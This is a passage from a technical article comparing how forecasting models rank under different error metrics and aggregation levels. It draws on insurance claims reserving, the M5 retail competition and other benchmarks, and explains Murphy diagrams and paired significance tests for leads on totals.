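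For the latest accident year, which holds 77% of the outstanding cost, the second network was the best of the seven on both the total and the claims. An insurer that looked only at that year would see no conflict between the two levels.

The models' RMSEs also differ very little, by only 1.5% between the best and worst in the latest year, while their errors on the full total range from 122 to 1,072. Adding the open or closed status to the regression on payments improved the results more than most other changes. It lowered the latest year's RMSE from 8.218 to 8.135 and cut that year's shortfall from 1,126 to 263. This makes sense because a closed claim rarely leads to further payments.

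One portfolio gives only one total per model, so we can't tell whether the transformer would come closest again. Richman and Wüthrich trained each network partly on its own earlier forecasts, because the final costs of recent claims aren't available yet. When they trained the first network on the true final costs instead, which no insurer could do, its error on the total grew from 296 to 377. If perfect training data can make the total slightly worse, a difference of that size between two models is weak evidence that one predicts totals better.

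The results also don't show which part of a model's design matters. The first network could forecast only positive amounts and combined its inputs by multiplication, while the second had no such restriction. The additive models did better on these claims, but *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* does not establish why.

### What case estimates add

All the comparisons so far are between different types of model. Two of the studies also compared the same type of network trained with and without case estimates.

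In the simulated portfolios of Avanzi and colleagues, every metric gave the same answer:

| Feed-forward network | Mean total error | MALE | MSLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| With case estimates | −7.7% | 0.550 | 0.633 |
| Without case estimates | −19.3% | 0.712 | 1.143 |

The network with case estimates had the smaller absolute total error in 45 of the 50 portfolios, and the lower MALE and MSLE in all 50. Case estimates helped with both totals and individual claims because the simulator provides few other details about a claim, and a claim reported last month may have no payments yet.

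Without case estimates, the network forecast far too little for claims in their first ten quarters after notification, especially in the first three. It forecast too much for older claims, which offset part of the shortfall, so its total error of −19.3% was smaller than its error on the newer claims. With case estimates, the forecasts were more accurate for claims of every age.

The network without case estimates did better than the case estimates by most measures. It had the smaller absolute total error in 47 portfolios and the lower MALE in 45. But the two were nearly tied when wins were weighted by outstanding cost, with the network at 50.7%. The handlers' case estimates were low on average but still informative about single claims.

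Avanzi and colleagues then deliberately made the case estimates worse, cutting each one by 70% to 90% at notification and reducing the cut as the claim approached settlement. The case estimates alone now understated the total by 63.5%. A network trained on them corrected most of this shortfall, but its mean total error still grew from −7.7% to −13.4%, while its MALE rose only from 0.550 to 0.580.

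The cut did more damage to the total because it shifted all the new claims in the same direction. When the team instead added random noise, which was as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it, the typical scores barely changed.

The results on real data were less clear. Richman and Wüthrich's second portfolio contains 21,991 liability claims, with case estimates from the insurer's claims handlers. The true outstanding cost was 11,494. The last row of the table comes from *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving*. The RMSEs run from the oldest accident year that still had payments outstanding through the latest accident year.

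| Model | Miss on the total | RMSE, year 2 | RMSE, year 3 | RMSE, year 4 | RMSE, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain ladder | −2,893 (−25.2%) | 2.717 | 19.988 | 12.400 | 14.901 |
| Network with case estimates | −1,989 (−17.3%) | 4.483 | 18.574 | 11.704 | 13.907 |
| Network without case estimates | −1,655 (−14.4%) | 5.072 | 20.079 | 12.026 | 14.282 |
| Regression with case estimates | −2,543 (−22.1%) | 2.571 | 17.749 | 8.794 | 13.872 |

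*Richman and Wüthrich print the second miss as −1,894, but their forecast and actual totals differ by 1,989.*

Dropping the case estimates made the network's total more accurate but raised its RMSE in every accident year, by between 3% and 13%. On these figures the ranking does reverse, which is puzzling because the network predicted the total better with less information.

Much of the improvement came from the latest accident year, where the forecast was 575 too low with case estimates and 415 too high without them. That excess offset part of the large shortfalls in years 3 and 4. The absolute errors for the four years add up to almost the same amount in both versions, 2,790 with case estimates and 2,769 without.

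Two claims from accident year 3 that turned out to be severe also had a large influence. They led to payments of 1,874 after the valuation date, or 16% of the total outstanding cost. The data contained no sign of this, so Richman and Wüthrich treat these payments as pure chance.

The payments came too late to affect the training, so we can recalculate the errors without them. Without those payments, the total from the network with case estimates would have been 115 too low, and the total from the network without case estimates would have been 219 too high. The network with case estimates would then have been more accurate on the total as well as on the claims. Two claims out of nearly 22,000 decided which network had the better total, so this reversal is weak evidence that case estimates make a reserve less accurate.

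Those two claims should still count in the score because the insurer had to pay them. When costs are very skewed, just a few items like these can determine the error on a total.

The evidence that case estimates help with single claims is stronger. In *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving*, adding case estimates to a regression on payments and claim status lowered the RMSE in all four accident years. In year 4, the RMSE fell by 29%, from 12.339 to 8.794.

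That regression had a lower RMSE than the earlier network with case estimates in every accident year, but it missed the total by 2,543, compared with 1,989 for the network. Without the late payments on the two severe claims, the regression would still have been 669 too low and the network 115 too low, so those claims don't explain the reversal. In year 2, the network was 400 too high and the regression only 81 too high, and the network's larger error made its total look better by offsetting more of its underestimates in other years. The network also used details that the regression left out, such as the month of the accident and the delay in reporting, so the models differ in more than form.

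## How often does the choice of metric or level change which model wins?

Several of the reversals in insurance depended on a single portfolio, and one depended on two claims. There are larger comparisons in retail, energy and finance. In most of them, the clearly best and worst models keep their ranks when the metric changes, while models with similar scores often swap. Measuring error on totals instead of individual items can reorder even the leading models.

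### Retail sales at twelve levels

M5 was a 2020 forecasting competition that used sales data from Walmart. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 5,507 teams forecast the daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores, up to 28 days ahead. Each team submitted a forecast for every product in every store, and the organisers added these up by product, department, store and state, and for all ten stores together. The same item forecasts therefore had to be accurate at every level, as in claims reserving.

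The organisers scored each level with the RMSSE, a scaled version of the RMSE, and gave more weight to series with higher revenue. The overall score was the average over the twelve levels. At the top level, the score measured how well a team forecast total sales for each day, which is harder than forecasting one total for the whole month.

The strongest benchmark was exponential smoothing, a simple method that averages past sales with more weight on recent days. The organisers applied it to each product in each store and added up the forecasts. Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat it overall. The table shows how much lower the top three teams' errors were.

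| Level | Number of series | Winner | Runner-up | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 1 | 53% | 56% | 45% |
| State | 3 | 40% | 43% | 38% |
| Store | 10 | 31% | 28% | 27% |
| Category | 3 | 42% | 49% | 36% |
| Department | 7 | 34% | 37% | 29% |
| State and category | 9 | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| State and department | 21 | 28% | 26% | 24% |
| Store and category | 30 | 25% | 23% | 21% |
| Store and department | 70 | 21% | 18% | 18% |
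| Product | 3,049 | 5% | −1% | 6% |
| Product and state | 9,147 | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Product and store | 30,490 | 3% | 1% | 4% |

*Reduction in error compared with the benchmark, calculated from the published scores.*

The top 50 teams had an average gain of 40% on total sales but only 3% at the three product levels. The winner beat the benchmark at every level, so a retailer choosing between those two would have made the same choice whichever level it used.

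The order of the leading teams changed a lot between levels. The winner came eighth on total sales and eleventh on products in single stores, while the runner-up came third and 48th. The team with the best forecast of total sales was only 28th overall, and the team with the worst forecast of total sales among the top 50 was sixth on products in single stores. Only three of the 50 teams did worse than the benchmark on products, and those three came second, third and fifth on total sales.

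Among the top 50 teams, those that did better on the total tended to do worse on the items. The rank correlation between the top level and the bottom level, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.45, on a scale where 1 means the two orderings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Part of this is a selection effect. A team that did badly at both levels would not have reached the top 50, so a team that forecast the total poorly needed strong results elsewhere. The organisers also ran 24 benchmark methods, which they did not select for accuracy. The rank correlation among these is about +0.73. They range from very poor to good, and a poor one is usually poor at both levels.

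Even so, some benchmarks rank differently at different levels. The seasonal naive method forecasts each day's sales by repeating those of the same weekday a week earlier. Croston's method, designed for products that sell only occasionally, forecasts the same average amount every day. The seasonal naive method's error was 38% lower than Croston's on total sales but 27% higher on individual products in single stores. A single product's sales on a given day are largely chance, so repeating them adds last week's noise to this week's. Most of that noise cancels in the total, leaving the weekly pattern, which Croston's method ignores.

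Makridakis and colleagues also ranked the teams on each series and averaged the ranks, without weighting by revenue. Since 99.6% of the series are at the three product levels, the average rank almost entirely measures accuracy on items. The winner fell to 13th and the runner-up to 47th. In the previous competition, M4, whose series were equally weighted and mostly unrelated, the five teams with the lowest errors also had the five best average ranks.

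Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, found that the runner-up beat the benchmark on only 6.7% of series, compared with 58.5% for the winner. He thinks this is largely because the runner-up submitted only whole numbers. Rounding probably made the forecasts slightly worse for most slow-selling products, and a slight loss counts the same as a large one when only wins are counted. On 19.3% of series, the benchmark beat all of the top five teams.

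### Car sales from brand to model variant

*Automobile demand forecasting* also scores models level by level, using monthly sales from a German premium car manufacturer. Five methods have scores at every level: the best of several standard statistical methods and four versions of LightGBM, a program that builds boosted trees.

| Level | Statistical | Direct | Recursive | Hybrid | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
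| Brand | 0.640 | 1.145 | 0.750 | 1.267 | 1.020 |
| Market | 0.648 | 0.606 | 0.638 | 0.730 | 0.579 |
| Market and product cluster | 0.608 | 0.621 | 0.618 | 0.804 | 0.546 |
| Market and product line | 0.579 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.675 | 0.436 |
| Market and product type | 0.539 | 0.581 | 0.576 | 0.478 | 0.516 |

*RMSSE at each level; lower is better.*

The hybrid version is the worst of the five at the four upper levels and the best at the lowest. For the brand as a whole, the simple statistical method has the lowest error by a clear margin.

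The choice of metric also changes the ranking here. *Automobile demand forecasting* uses RMSSE to score each method's single-number forecasts, and it separately scores forecasts of a range of quantiles, from low to high demand, which describe the uncertainty around that number. For the brand, the statistical method comes first on RMSSE but last on the quantile forecasts.

This evidence is weaker than M5's about the effect of adding up forecasts. The team seems to have fitted separate models at each level, since some of its other methods had too little data to run at the upper levels. So the hybrid's poor brand forecast is probably not the sum of its good product-type forecasts. The same limit applies to Sevlian and Rajagopal's Californian electricity study, in which models that nearly tied on single homes differed widely in accuracy on large groups.

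### Changing the metric but not the level

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021) compares the average ranks of forecasting methods under different metrics in a large empirical study. It finds only small discrepancies between metrics, especially between metrics of the same kind, such as two percentage errors. This is good evidence that a broad ranking of methods doesn't usually depend on the metric. However, an average rank over many series can hide reversals on particular ones, and the finding doesn't cover errors on totals.

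The rankings agree even more closely for electricity-market forecasts. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) ranks 40 entries that forecast the next day's electricity price, wind power, solar power and consumption in six European market zones. It reports each entry's MAE and RMSE relative to a forecast that repeats last week's values. The rank correlation between MAE and RMSE, calculated from these results, is 0.99, and the same three entries lead on both.

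Only one entry, a linear regression on past values, moves by more than four places, from 33rd on MAE to a tie for 25th on RMSE. Genov and colleagues note that their regressions forecast means because they are fitted by squared error, while most of the pre-trained models forecast medians, which gives those models an advantage on MAE. This difference could explain the regression's move, but it hardly affects the rest of the ranking.

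The agreement is weaker in a benchmark of data traffic from the payment company Alipay. Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *QUITOBENCH*, tested ten models on 1,290 series in 18 settings each. They ranked the models in every test and averaged the ranks. The orderings by MAE and by mean squared error (MSE) have a rank correlation of 0.73. A network called CrossFormer comes first on both, and the same three models come last. The six in between all move:

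| Model | Training | Place by MAE | Place by MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | pre-trained on other data | 2 | 5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | pre-trained on other data | 3 | 6 |
| PatchTST | trained on this data | 4 | 2 |
| TiRex | pre-trained on other data | 5 | 7 |
| iTransformer | trained on this data | 6 | 3 |
| TSMixer | trained on this data | 7 | 4 |

The overall correlation of 0.73 depends entirely on the four models whose ranks don't change. Among the other six, it is −0.26. Someone choosing between a pre-trained model and one trained on the company's own data could reach opposite conclusions from the two metrics.

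All three pre-trained models do worse on squared error. Genov and colleagues say that the model families of Chronos-2 and TiRex output medians, which may explain why those two do worse. But TimesFM, which they list among the models that output means, falls just as far. Xue and colleagues attribute the changes to squared error's greater sensitivity to large misses.

The model with the lowest MAE also had the lowest MSE in only 54.4% of single tests. Agreement depended on how predictable the series were. The rank correlation was 0.98 for predictable series with a strong trend and little seasonality, but 0.44 for unpredictable series with a strong trend and strong seasonality.

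Averaging ranks rather than errors also affects which model wins. One group of series, with strong trends, little seasonality and a lot of randomness, has much larger squared errors than the rest. TimesFM's MSE there is 565 and CrossFormer's is 587, while both are below 7 in every other group. If we average the squared errors over all the series, that group dominates the average and TimesFM comes first of the ten models, instead of sixth by average rank.

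### Volatility forecasts

A finance study shows a clearer conflict between metrics. Volatility measures how much an asset's price moves, and banks use volatility forecasts to set risk limits. *Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting* (Chagas, Bento and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models that forecast volatility over the next five days for two cryptocurrencies and five exchange-traded funds.

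They sorted the test days into calm, intermediate and stressed market states and calculated each model's bias in each state. They also calculated an economic loss that penalises forecasts that are too low more heavily than those that are too high, with extra weight on the most volatile tenth of outcomes. These are six of the models:

| Model | RMSE | Largest bias in any market state | Economic loss |
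|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 0.025 | −0.006 | 0.012 |
| Elastic net, a linear regression | 0.026 | −0.002 | 0.013 |
| HAR-RV, a regression on past volatility | 0.026 | +0.002 | 0.012 |
| Current volatility, repeated | 0.032 | – | 0.012 |
| iTransformer | 0.034 | +0.014 | 0.020 |
| PatchTST | 0.036 | +0.014 | 0.021 |

The LSTM ranks first on RMSE, but its forecasts in the intermediate state are too low by more than chance would easily explain. It ranks 13th on a score that compares each model's largest bias in any state with its overall bias and RMSE, while the elastic net ranks first. A forecast that simply repeats the current volatility ranks 13th on RMSE, but its economic loss matches the LSTM's to three decimals.

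That bias score is flawed because a large RMSE improves it. The iTransformer's largest bias is more than twice the LSTM's, but its score is slightly better. The LSTM's fall doesn't depend on this flaw, though, because its largest bias is also among the worst when measured directly.

The change in order is less dramatic than the ranks suggest, because 12 of the 16 models have an RMSE between 0.025 and 0.027, and a tiny difference can move a model several places. As in the Alipay data, the rankings match at the bottom. Chagas and colleagues find that the two models with the highest RMSE also have the highest economic loss.

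The economic loss should sometimes rank models differently from the RMSE. The mean is the best forecast under RMSE, but if forecasts that are too low cost more than those that are too high, the best forecast under the economic loss is above the mean. The LSTM does well on both metrics. Its economic loss ties for the lowest of the 16 models to three decimals, which its RMSE alone could not have shown.

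### Why some rankings hold and others change

If two models' error distributions have the same shape but one model's errors are 10% smaller, that model wins on MAE, RMSE and any other metric that rises with the size of the errors. For example, when errors are unbiased and normally distributed, MAE is always about 0.80 times RMSE, so they rank such models the same way. MAE and RMSE can rank models differently only if the shapes differ, such as when one model makes mostly small errors and a few huge ones.

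A difference in the shape of two models' error distributions also has to outweigh the gap in accuracy between them to change which one wins. In *EnergyBench*, the linear regression on past values has an MAE 4% higher than that of the pre-trained model Chronos-Bolt, but an RMSE 2% lower. The ratio of relative RMSE to relative MAE varies only from 0.96 to 1.15 across all 40 entries, so an entry whose MAE is a quarter higher than another's cannot have a lower RMSE. Since the entries' MAEs run from 0.24 to 1.00, most pairs are too far apart for switching between these metrics to change their order.

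Skewed outcomes make the winning model more likely to change with the metric or level, because they separate the mean from the median and produce the rare, very large errors that affect RMSE most. Unpredictable series also make a change more likely, because every model makes large errors on them and the models' scores end up close together.

Bias can decide the ranking on totals while leaving the item scores nearly tied, so it matters most when the level changes. The M5 scores have this pattern among the top 50 teams. The worst error on products in single stores was only 4% higher than the best, while the worst error on all sales combined was more than twice the best.

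### Two metrics with the same target can still disagree

Using only metrics that target the mean removes one cause of these conflicts, but not all of them. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2018) cites Andrew Patton's result that two scoring functions that are both strictly consistent for the mean can rank the same two forecasts differently in a limited sample. If both forecasts are imperfect, the rankings can differ even with unlimited data.

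Suppose an item's mean outcome is 100, and one model forecasts 60 while another forecasts 150. Squared error and QLIKE, the ratio-based metric described earlier, both have their lowest expected score when the forecast equals the mean. The table shows how much higher the expected score is for each model's forecast than for a forecast of 100.

| Forecast | Squared error | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 0.156 |
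| 150 | 2,500 | 0.072 |

Squared error ranks the forecast of 60 first because it is closer to the actual value of 100 in units, while QLIKE ranks the forecast of 150 first because it is closer as a ratio. Both metrics would rank a forecast of exactly 100 above either one.

The two metrics can disagree here only because the forecasts lie on opposite sides of the mean. When both forecasts are too low or both are too high, the one nearer the mean has the better expected score on every strictly consistent metric. This property, which Fissler and Ziegel call order-sensitivity, applies to one item at a time. Across a portfolio, one model may be nearer the mean on small items and the other on large ones, so metrics that weight those items differently can disagree.

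Patton also identified a case in which the order is guaranteed. Suppose each model forecasts the correct mean given what it knows, and one model knows everything the other does and more. For a correct forecast $X$ of an outcome $Y$, the expected value of any Bregman function, the general form of a consistent metric for the mean, reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)]$$

The better-informed model can tell apart items that the other model treats as alike, so its forecasts vary around the other model's. This extra variation can raise the average of a convex function $\phi$ but cannot lower it. The better-informed model's expected penalty is therefore no higher, whichever convex function we choose.

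Real models rarely meet these conditions. They estimate means from limited data, and two models may each use information the other lacks. For example, one claims model may use the payment history and another the type of injury.

### How to read a Murphy diagram

An analyst can compare two models on all the consistent metrics for the mean at once, instead of picking one. Werner Ehm, Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2016, using a graph they called a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy.

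The method breaks every such metric down into simple penalties, each with its own threshold $\theta$:

$$S_\theta(x, y) = \begin{cases} \lvert y - \theta \rvert & \text{if } \theta \text{ lies between the forecast } x \text{ and the outcome } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This penalty can be read as the loss from a wrong buying decision. Suppose a company buys an item at price $\theta$ whenever the item's forecast value is higher than that price. If the forecast is 20, the price is 12 and the true value is 10, the company buys and loses 2. If the forecast and the true value are both above or both below the price, the company makes the right decision and the penalty is zero.

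Every Bregman function is a weighted sum of these penalties over all thresholds, with weight $\phi''(\theta)$, the curvature of $\phi$ at the threshold:

$$S(x, y) = \int \phi''(\theta)\, S_\theta(x, y)\, d\theta$$

Squared error gives every threshold a weight of 2. QLIKE gives each threshold a weight of $1/\theta^2$, so low thresholds count for much more.

A Murphy diagram has the threshold on the horizontal axis and the average penalty over all items on the vertical axis, with one curve for each model. As an example, take two items with outcomes of 10 and 100. Model A forecasts 20 and 100, and model B forecasts 10 and 80. These are some of the points on their curves:

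| Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 | 4 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 82 | 0 | 9 |
| 95 | 0 | 2.5 |

Model A's curve is above B's between 10 and 20, and B's is above A's between 80 and 100. Neither model is better at every threshold, so the winner depends on the metric. A has the lower mean squared error, which is twice the area under the curve, at 50 against 200 for B. B has the lower average QLIKE, at 0.013 against 0.097, because A's mistake is at low thresholds, which QLIKE weights more heavily.

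If one model's curve is never above the other's, that model does at least as well on every consistent metric for the mean, so the choice among these metrics doesn't matter. If the curves cross, the analyst can check which thresholds matter for the decision. For example, an insurer worried about expensive claims would look at the right side of the diagram. Curves from real data are noisy, so a small gap or a single crossing may be due to chance.

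A Murphy diagram of item forecasts cannot show which model has the better total, so the forecasts must also be added up. Suppose half of a portfolio's items cost 50 and half cost 150. The first model forecasts 100 for every item, and its total is exactly right. The second forecasts 50 for the cheap items and 147 for the expensive ones, so its total is 1.5% too low. Yet the second model's curve is never above the first's, and it wins by a wide margin on both squared error and QLIKE.

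## When is a lead on totals more than luck?

A single test period produces thousands of errors on items but only one error on the total, so comparing two models on the total has a sample size of one. Richman and Wüthrich's accident portfolio, for example, contains 66,639 claims but only one total for each of their seven models to predict.

### How often the worse model comes closer

Suppose two models are both unbiased, and their errors on the total are independent and normally distributed. The standard deviation is 4% for model A and 5% for model B, so A is better in the long run. The chance that B comes closer on a single total is

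$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{4}{5} \approx 0.43$$

The worse model, B, therefore has the smaller error on a single period's total about 43% of the time, and adding test periods reduces that chance only slowly. B still has the lower RMSE on totals 25% of the time after ten independent periods and 6% after fifty. If the models' errors on 10,000 independent items differed in the same proportion, B would almost never have the lower item RMSE.

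In practice the two errors are not independent, because both models are forecasting the same outcome. If claims turn out more expensive than anyone could have predicted, both totals will be too low. Suppose this outcome noise accounts for all of A's 4% standard deviation, and B adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 3%. B's standard deviation is still 5%, since $4^2 + 3^2 = 5^2$, but B now comes closer only 39% of the time, because much of the noise is common to both models and cancels in the comparison.

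Shared noise doesn't always make the better model easier to identify, though. If the outcome noise rises from 4% to 10% and the models stay the same, B comes closer 45% of the time.

Outcome noise can also favour a biased model. If A's total always equals the expected outcome and B's is always 3% above it, B comes closer whenever the actual outcome is more than 1.5% above expectations. With outcome noise of 4%, that happens 35% of the time. The two severe liability claims had this kind of effect on Richman and Wüthrich's networks, deciding which one had the better total.

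### Signed and absolute averages

With several test portfolios, an analyst can average the signed errors on the total to estimate bias, and average the absolute errors to measure how far off the total typically is. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the signed average but not in the absolute one.

A mean signed error therefore needs a measure of spread beside it. The two combine as

$$\text{mean squared total error} = (\text{mean signed error})^2 + \text{variance}$$

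An experiment by Avanzi and colleagues shows why the spread matters. They multiplied the case estimates in their 50 simulated portfolios by random factors between 0.7 and 1.3, drawing a new factor at each revision. They then retuned the feed-forward network and retrained it on these noisy inputs.

| Forecast | Mean signed total error | Standard deviation | Root mean squared total error |
|---|---|---|---|
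| Network, original case estimates | −7.7% | 6.9 | 10.3% |
| Network, noisy case estimates | −4.3% | 36.3 | 36.6% |
| Network, no case estimates | −19.3% | 9.2 | 21.4% |
| Original case estimates alone | −33.6% | 0.8 | 33.6% |

*The last column is calculated from the two before it.*

Noise brought the network's mean signed error closer to zero only because one portfolio's total was almost 250% too high. Most of the other totals were too low, and this one error raised the mean by about 5 percentage points. Without it, the mean would be roughly −9%, worse than the −7.7% of the network with the original inputs. The same portfolio accounts for more than nine-tenths of the variance.

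Leaving that portfolio out shows where the apparent improvement came from, but the error still counts against the model, because an insurer with that portfolio would have set aside about three and a half times what it needed. Avanzi and colleagues trained each network only once per portfolio, so a bad training run may have caused the error.

The network with the original inputs was closer on the total in 33 of the 50 portfolios. On individual claims, the two performed nearly equally. The original inputs gave the lower MALE in 27 portfolios and the lower MSLE in 25.

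### Paired tests

Comparing models portfolio by portfolio removes much of the noise they share. The simplest paired method is to count the portfolios on which each model has the smaller error. If two models were equally good, a split of 33 to 17 or wider across 50 portfolios would occur about 3% of the time.

A count ignores the size of each win. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes some account of it:

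1. For each portfolio, subtract one model's absolute total error from the other's.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, from 1 for the smallest to 50 for the largest.
3. Add up the ranks of the portfolios that each model won. If the models are equally good, each sum should be near 637.5.

Ranks also limit the influence of extreme errors. The portfolio with the 250% error can contribute a rank of at most 50.

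The recurrent network's lead over the feed-forward network on totals was also 33 to 17, but the Wilcoxon test gives stronger evidence for this lead than for the one in the experiment with noisy inputs. The 17 portfolios that the recurrent network lost have ranks adding up to 359, or about 21 each, so it tended to lose by small margins. The p-value is 0.0065, meaning that a result this lopsided would be rare if neither network had an advantage. In the noise experiment, the 17 losses of the network with the original inputs have an average rank of about 26, and the p-value is 0.052. That just misses the usual 5% threshold, but it doesn't show that noise is harmless.

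The evidence on individual claims is far stronger. The p-value for the feed-forward network's lead over the recurrent network on MALE is below one in a trillion.

The Diebold–Mariano test uses the full size of each difference. Fissler and colleagues describe it as a t-test on the differences between two models' scores:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is their number. The test can compare squared errors on claims or on totals, but for totals $n$ is the number of test periods. The test's power, the chance of detecting a real difference, depends on the ratio of the variance of the differences to the square of their mean.

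An analyst comparing models A and B would need roughly 170 periods to have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the errors were independent. If both models share the 4% outcome noise, about 70 would be enough. Seventy periods is less than six years of monthly totals for a retailer, but 70 years for an insurer that tests its reserve once a year.

Noise from fitting the models can also distort the test. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) proposes a version that keeps false positives at the stated rate, even if the analyst doesn't know how the forecasts were made.

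With very few portfolios, no result can be convincing on its own. With five, the smallest two-sided p-value the Wilcoxon test can give is 0.0625, even if one model is better on all five. This limit applies to the five CAS datasets in *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving*, where the agent's average total was much closer to the actual total than the network's.

### What counts as a separate test

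Tests like these assume that the differences are independent, or that the analyst has corrected for any dependence. Repeated forecasts of one item are not independent. Avanzi and colleagues create a training observation at the end of every quarter in which a claim is open, so a claim reported in quarter 2 and settled in quarter 6 appears four times. They treat these observations as independent in training, though they acknowledge that they are not. If the claim ends in an unexpectedly large payment, all four forecasts will probably be too low for the same reason. Their final test avoids the problem by using one forecast per open claim.

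Errors on different items can also be correlated. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) develops tests for comparing two forecasters across many countries, where a shock such as the global financial crisis affects the errors for every country. If each pair of items' score differences has a correlation of 0.01, the average difference over 10,000 items is only about as precise as an average over 99 independent items.

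Resampling is another way to check a lead. An analyst draws claims at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original portfolio. Each draw includes all the forecasts for that claim, so repeated forecasts don't count as extra evidence. The analyst then recalculates both models' totals and repeats the process thousands of times. If the lead often disappears, it depends on a few claims.

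*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) resamples whole series in a similar way, but without replacement, and scores models on random subsets drawn from 190 series. With 10 to 40 series, about the size of most existing benchmarks of this type, the models' ranges of scores overlap heavily, and the ranking can depend on which series are included. Larger subsets give steadier rankings, though partly because large subsets inevitably share most of their series.

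Resampling individual claims cannot measure luck that affected the whole period, because every resampled portfolio has the same inflation and court rulings as the original. To measure that luck, the analyst needs data from several periods and should resample whole periods.

The usual way to get more periods is to move the forecast date forward and test again. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that scores twelve models on new data every week, four different models held the lead within four weeks. Successive tests may still include some of the same items. For example, an insurance claim that stays open for five years appears in five yearly reserves, and one late payment on it can make all five too low.

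### What fifty simulated portfolios can show

Unlike a real insurer, Avanzi and colleagues had 50 separate portfolios generated by the same process and knew the final cost of every open claim, because they simulated the data. They suggest that resampling could partly replace the extra portfolios, and that testing at several dates could help check how robust a model is.

The p-value of 0.0065 is good evidence that the recurrent network would keep its lead on totals across more portfolios from this simulator. It doesn't show that the lead is large or that an individual insurer would see it. The network did better on totals in 66% of the portfolios, so an insurer with only one of these portfolios would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding the opposite.

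Averaging over 50 portfolios also can't remove the effect of choices made only once. The team used the settings from one separate portfolio in all 50, so a lucky choice for one network would have helped it every time. The lead on totals also depended on how the team split the claims, and its p-value rose to 0.44 with the random split.

### Choosing a model's settings by one total

It is risky to choose a model's settings, such as the size of a neural network, by the error on one total, because one of the candidate models may come close by chance. If 24 unbiased candidates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5%, the best of them will typically miss that total by only about 0.2%. On the next total it will miss by 4% on average, like any of the others. Real candidates learn from the same data, so their errors are correlated and the effect is weaker.

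*Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* divides the past data into three successive periods and picks the settings that give the most accurate overall total, so the choice depends on only a few totals.

The team gives several reasons. The insurer needs the total, and because the total is a sum of many forecasts, it should be fairly stable and symmetric by the central limit theorem. The obvious alternative, a squared error with extra weight on large claims, uses a weight that is itself one of the settings to choose. The team tried that alternative with the weight fixed, and the results on the most complex simulations were identical.

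The successful check is more convincing than the argument from the central limit theorem. Adding up many forecasts reduces independent noise, but it doesn't remove shared errors, and it lets opposite biases cancel. The agent's totals also weren't always stable. For one of the 30 simple portfolios, the forecast was 2.56 times the true amount. The weighted squared error penalises the error on each claim separately, so a candidate can't score well on it through cancellation alone.

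This problem also arose in the M5 retail competition, where some teams, including those that came second and fifth, multiplied all their forecasts by a constant that participants called a "magic number". Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, point out that the right multiplier makes any method's forecast of a single total perfect.

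They tested how much multipliers could change the rankings by giving each method the multiplier that worked best for it in hindsight. On the competition's metric, the rankings before and after this adjustment had a correlation of 0.98 for products in single stores but only 0.62 for total sales. A well-chosen multiplier for each method could therefore reorder the methods on totals while hardly affecting their order on items.

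A contest that rewards only first place can encourage such gambles. Fissler and colleagues note that a forecaster's chance of beating every competitor isn't directly linked to their expected score, so an honest forecast may not be the best way to win.

### Would M5 have the same ranking again?

Hewamalage and colleagues measured the *rank stability* of M5, meaning how well its rankings would carry over to similar data. They randomly split the 30,490 series, each for one product in one store, into two halves, ranked the top 50 teams on each half and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They did this for 76 random splits. In a separate test, they kept all the products and compared the rankings from the first 14 days with those from the last 14.

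| Level | Two halves of the products | Two halves of the test period |
|---|---|---|
| All sales, as one 28-day total | 0.66 | – |
| All sales, day by day | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| State | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Store | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Department | 0.60 | −0.13 |
| Product | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Product and store | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Official score, all twelve levels | 0.56 | −0.14 |

*Rank correlation among the top 50 teams on the competition's metric.*

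Model rankings based on item-level error carried over well to other products and fairly well to other days. Rankings based on error in total sales also carried over to other products, but hardly at all to the next fortnight. The two halves of the products cover the same days, so an event that affected the whole company would influence both rankings, and only a comparison across time can show how much the rankings depend on such events.

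The top 50 earned their places over all 28 days, so the selection effect described for totals and items also applies between the two fortnights. The negative correlation for the official score therefore doesn't mean that teams that were good in the first fortnight became bad in the second. The second half also required forecasts further ahead, which may suit different methods. Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that the exact order of the teams is unreliable, but that broad findings, such as the success of methods based on decision trees, probably hold.

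Stability is not enough reason to choose a metric. As they point out, ranking methods alphabetically would be perfectly stable but useless. A retailer that needs to forecast total sales still has to measure the error on total sales, over more than one month.

In *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, Ma and Fildes (2021) tested five models on the M5 data in five consecutive 28-day windows, the last of which decided the competition. Three of the models used boosted trees. The recursive model forecast each product one day ahead and used its own forecasts as inputs for later days. The direct model forecast each product for all 28 days without using earlier forecasts as inputs. The department model forecast sales for each department in each store, then divided them among the products.

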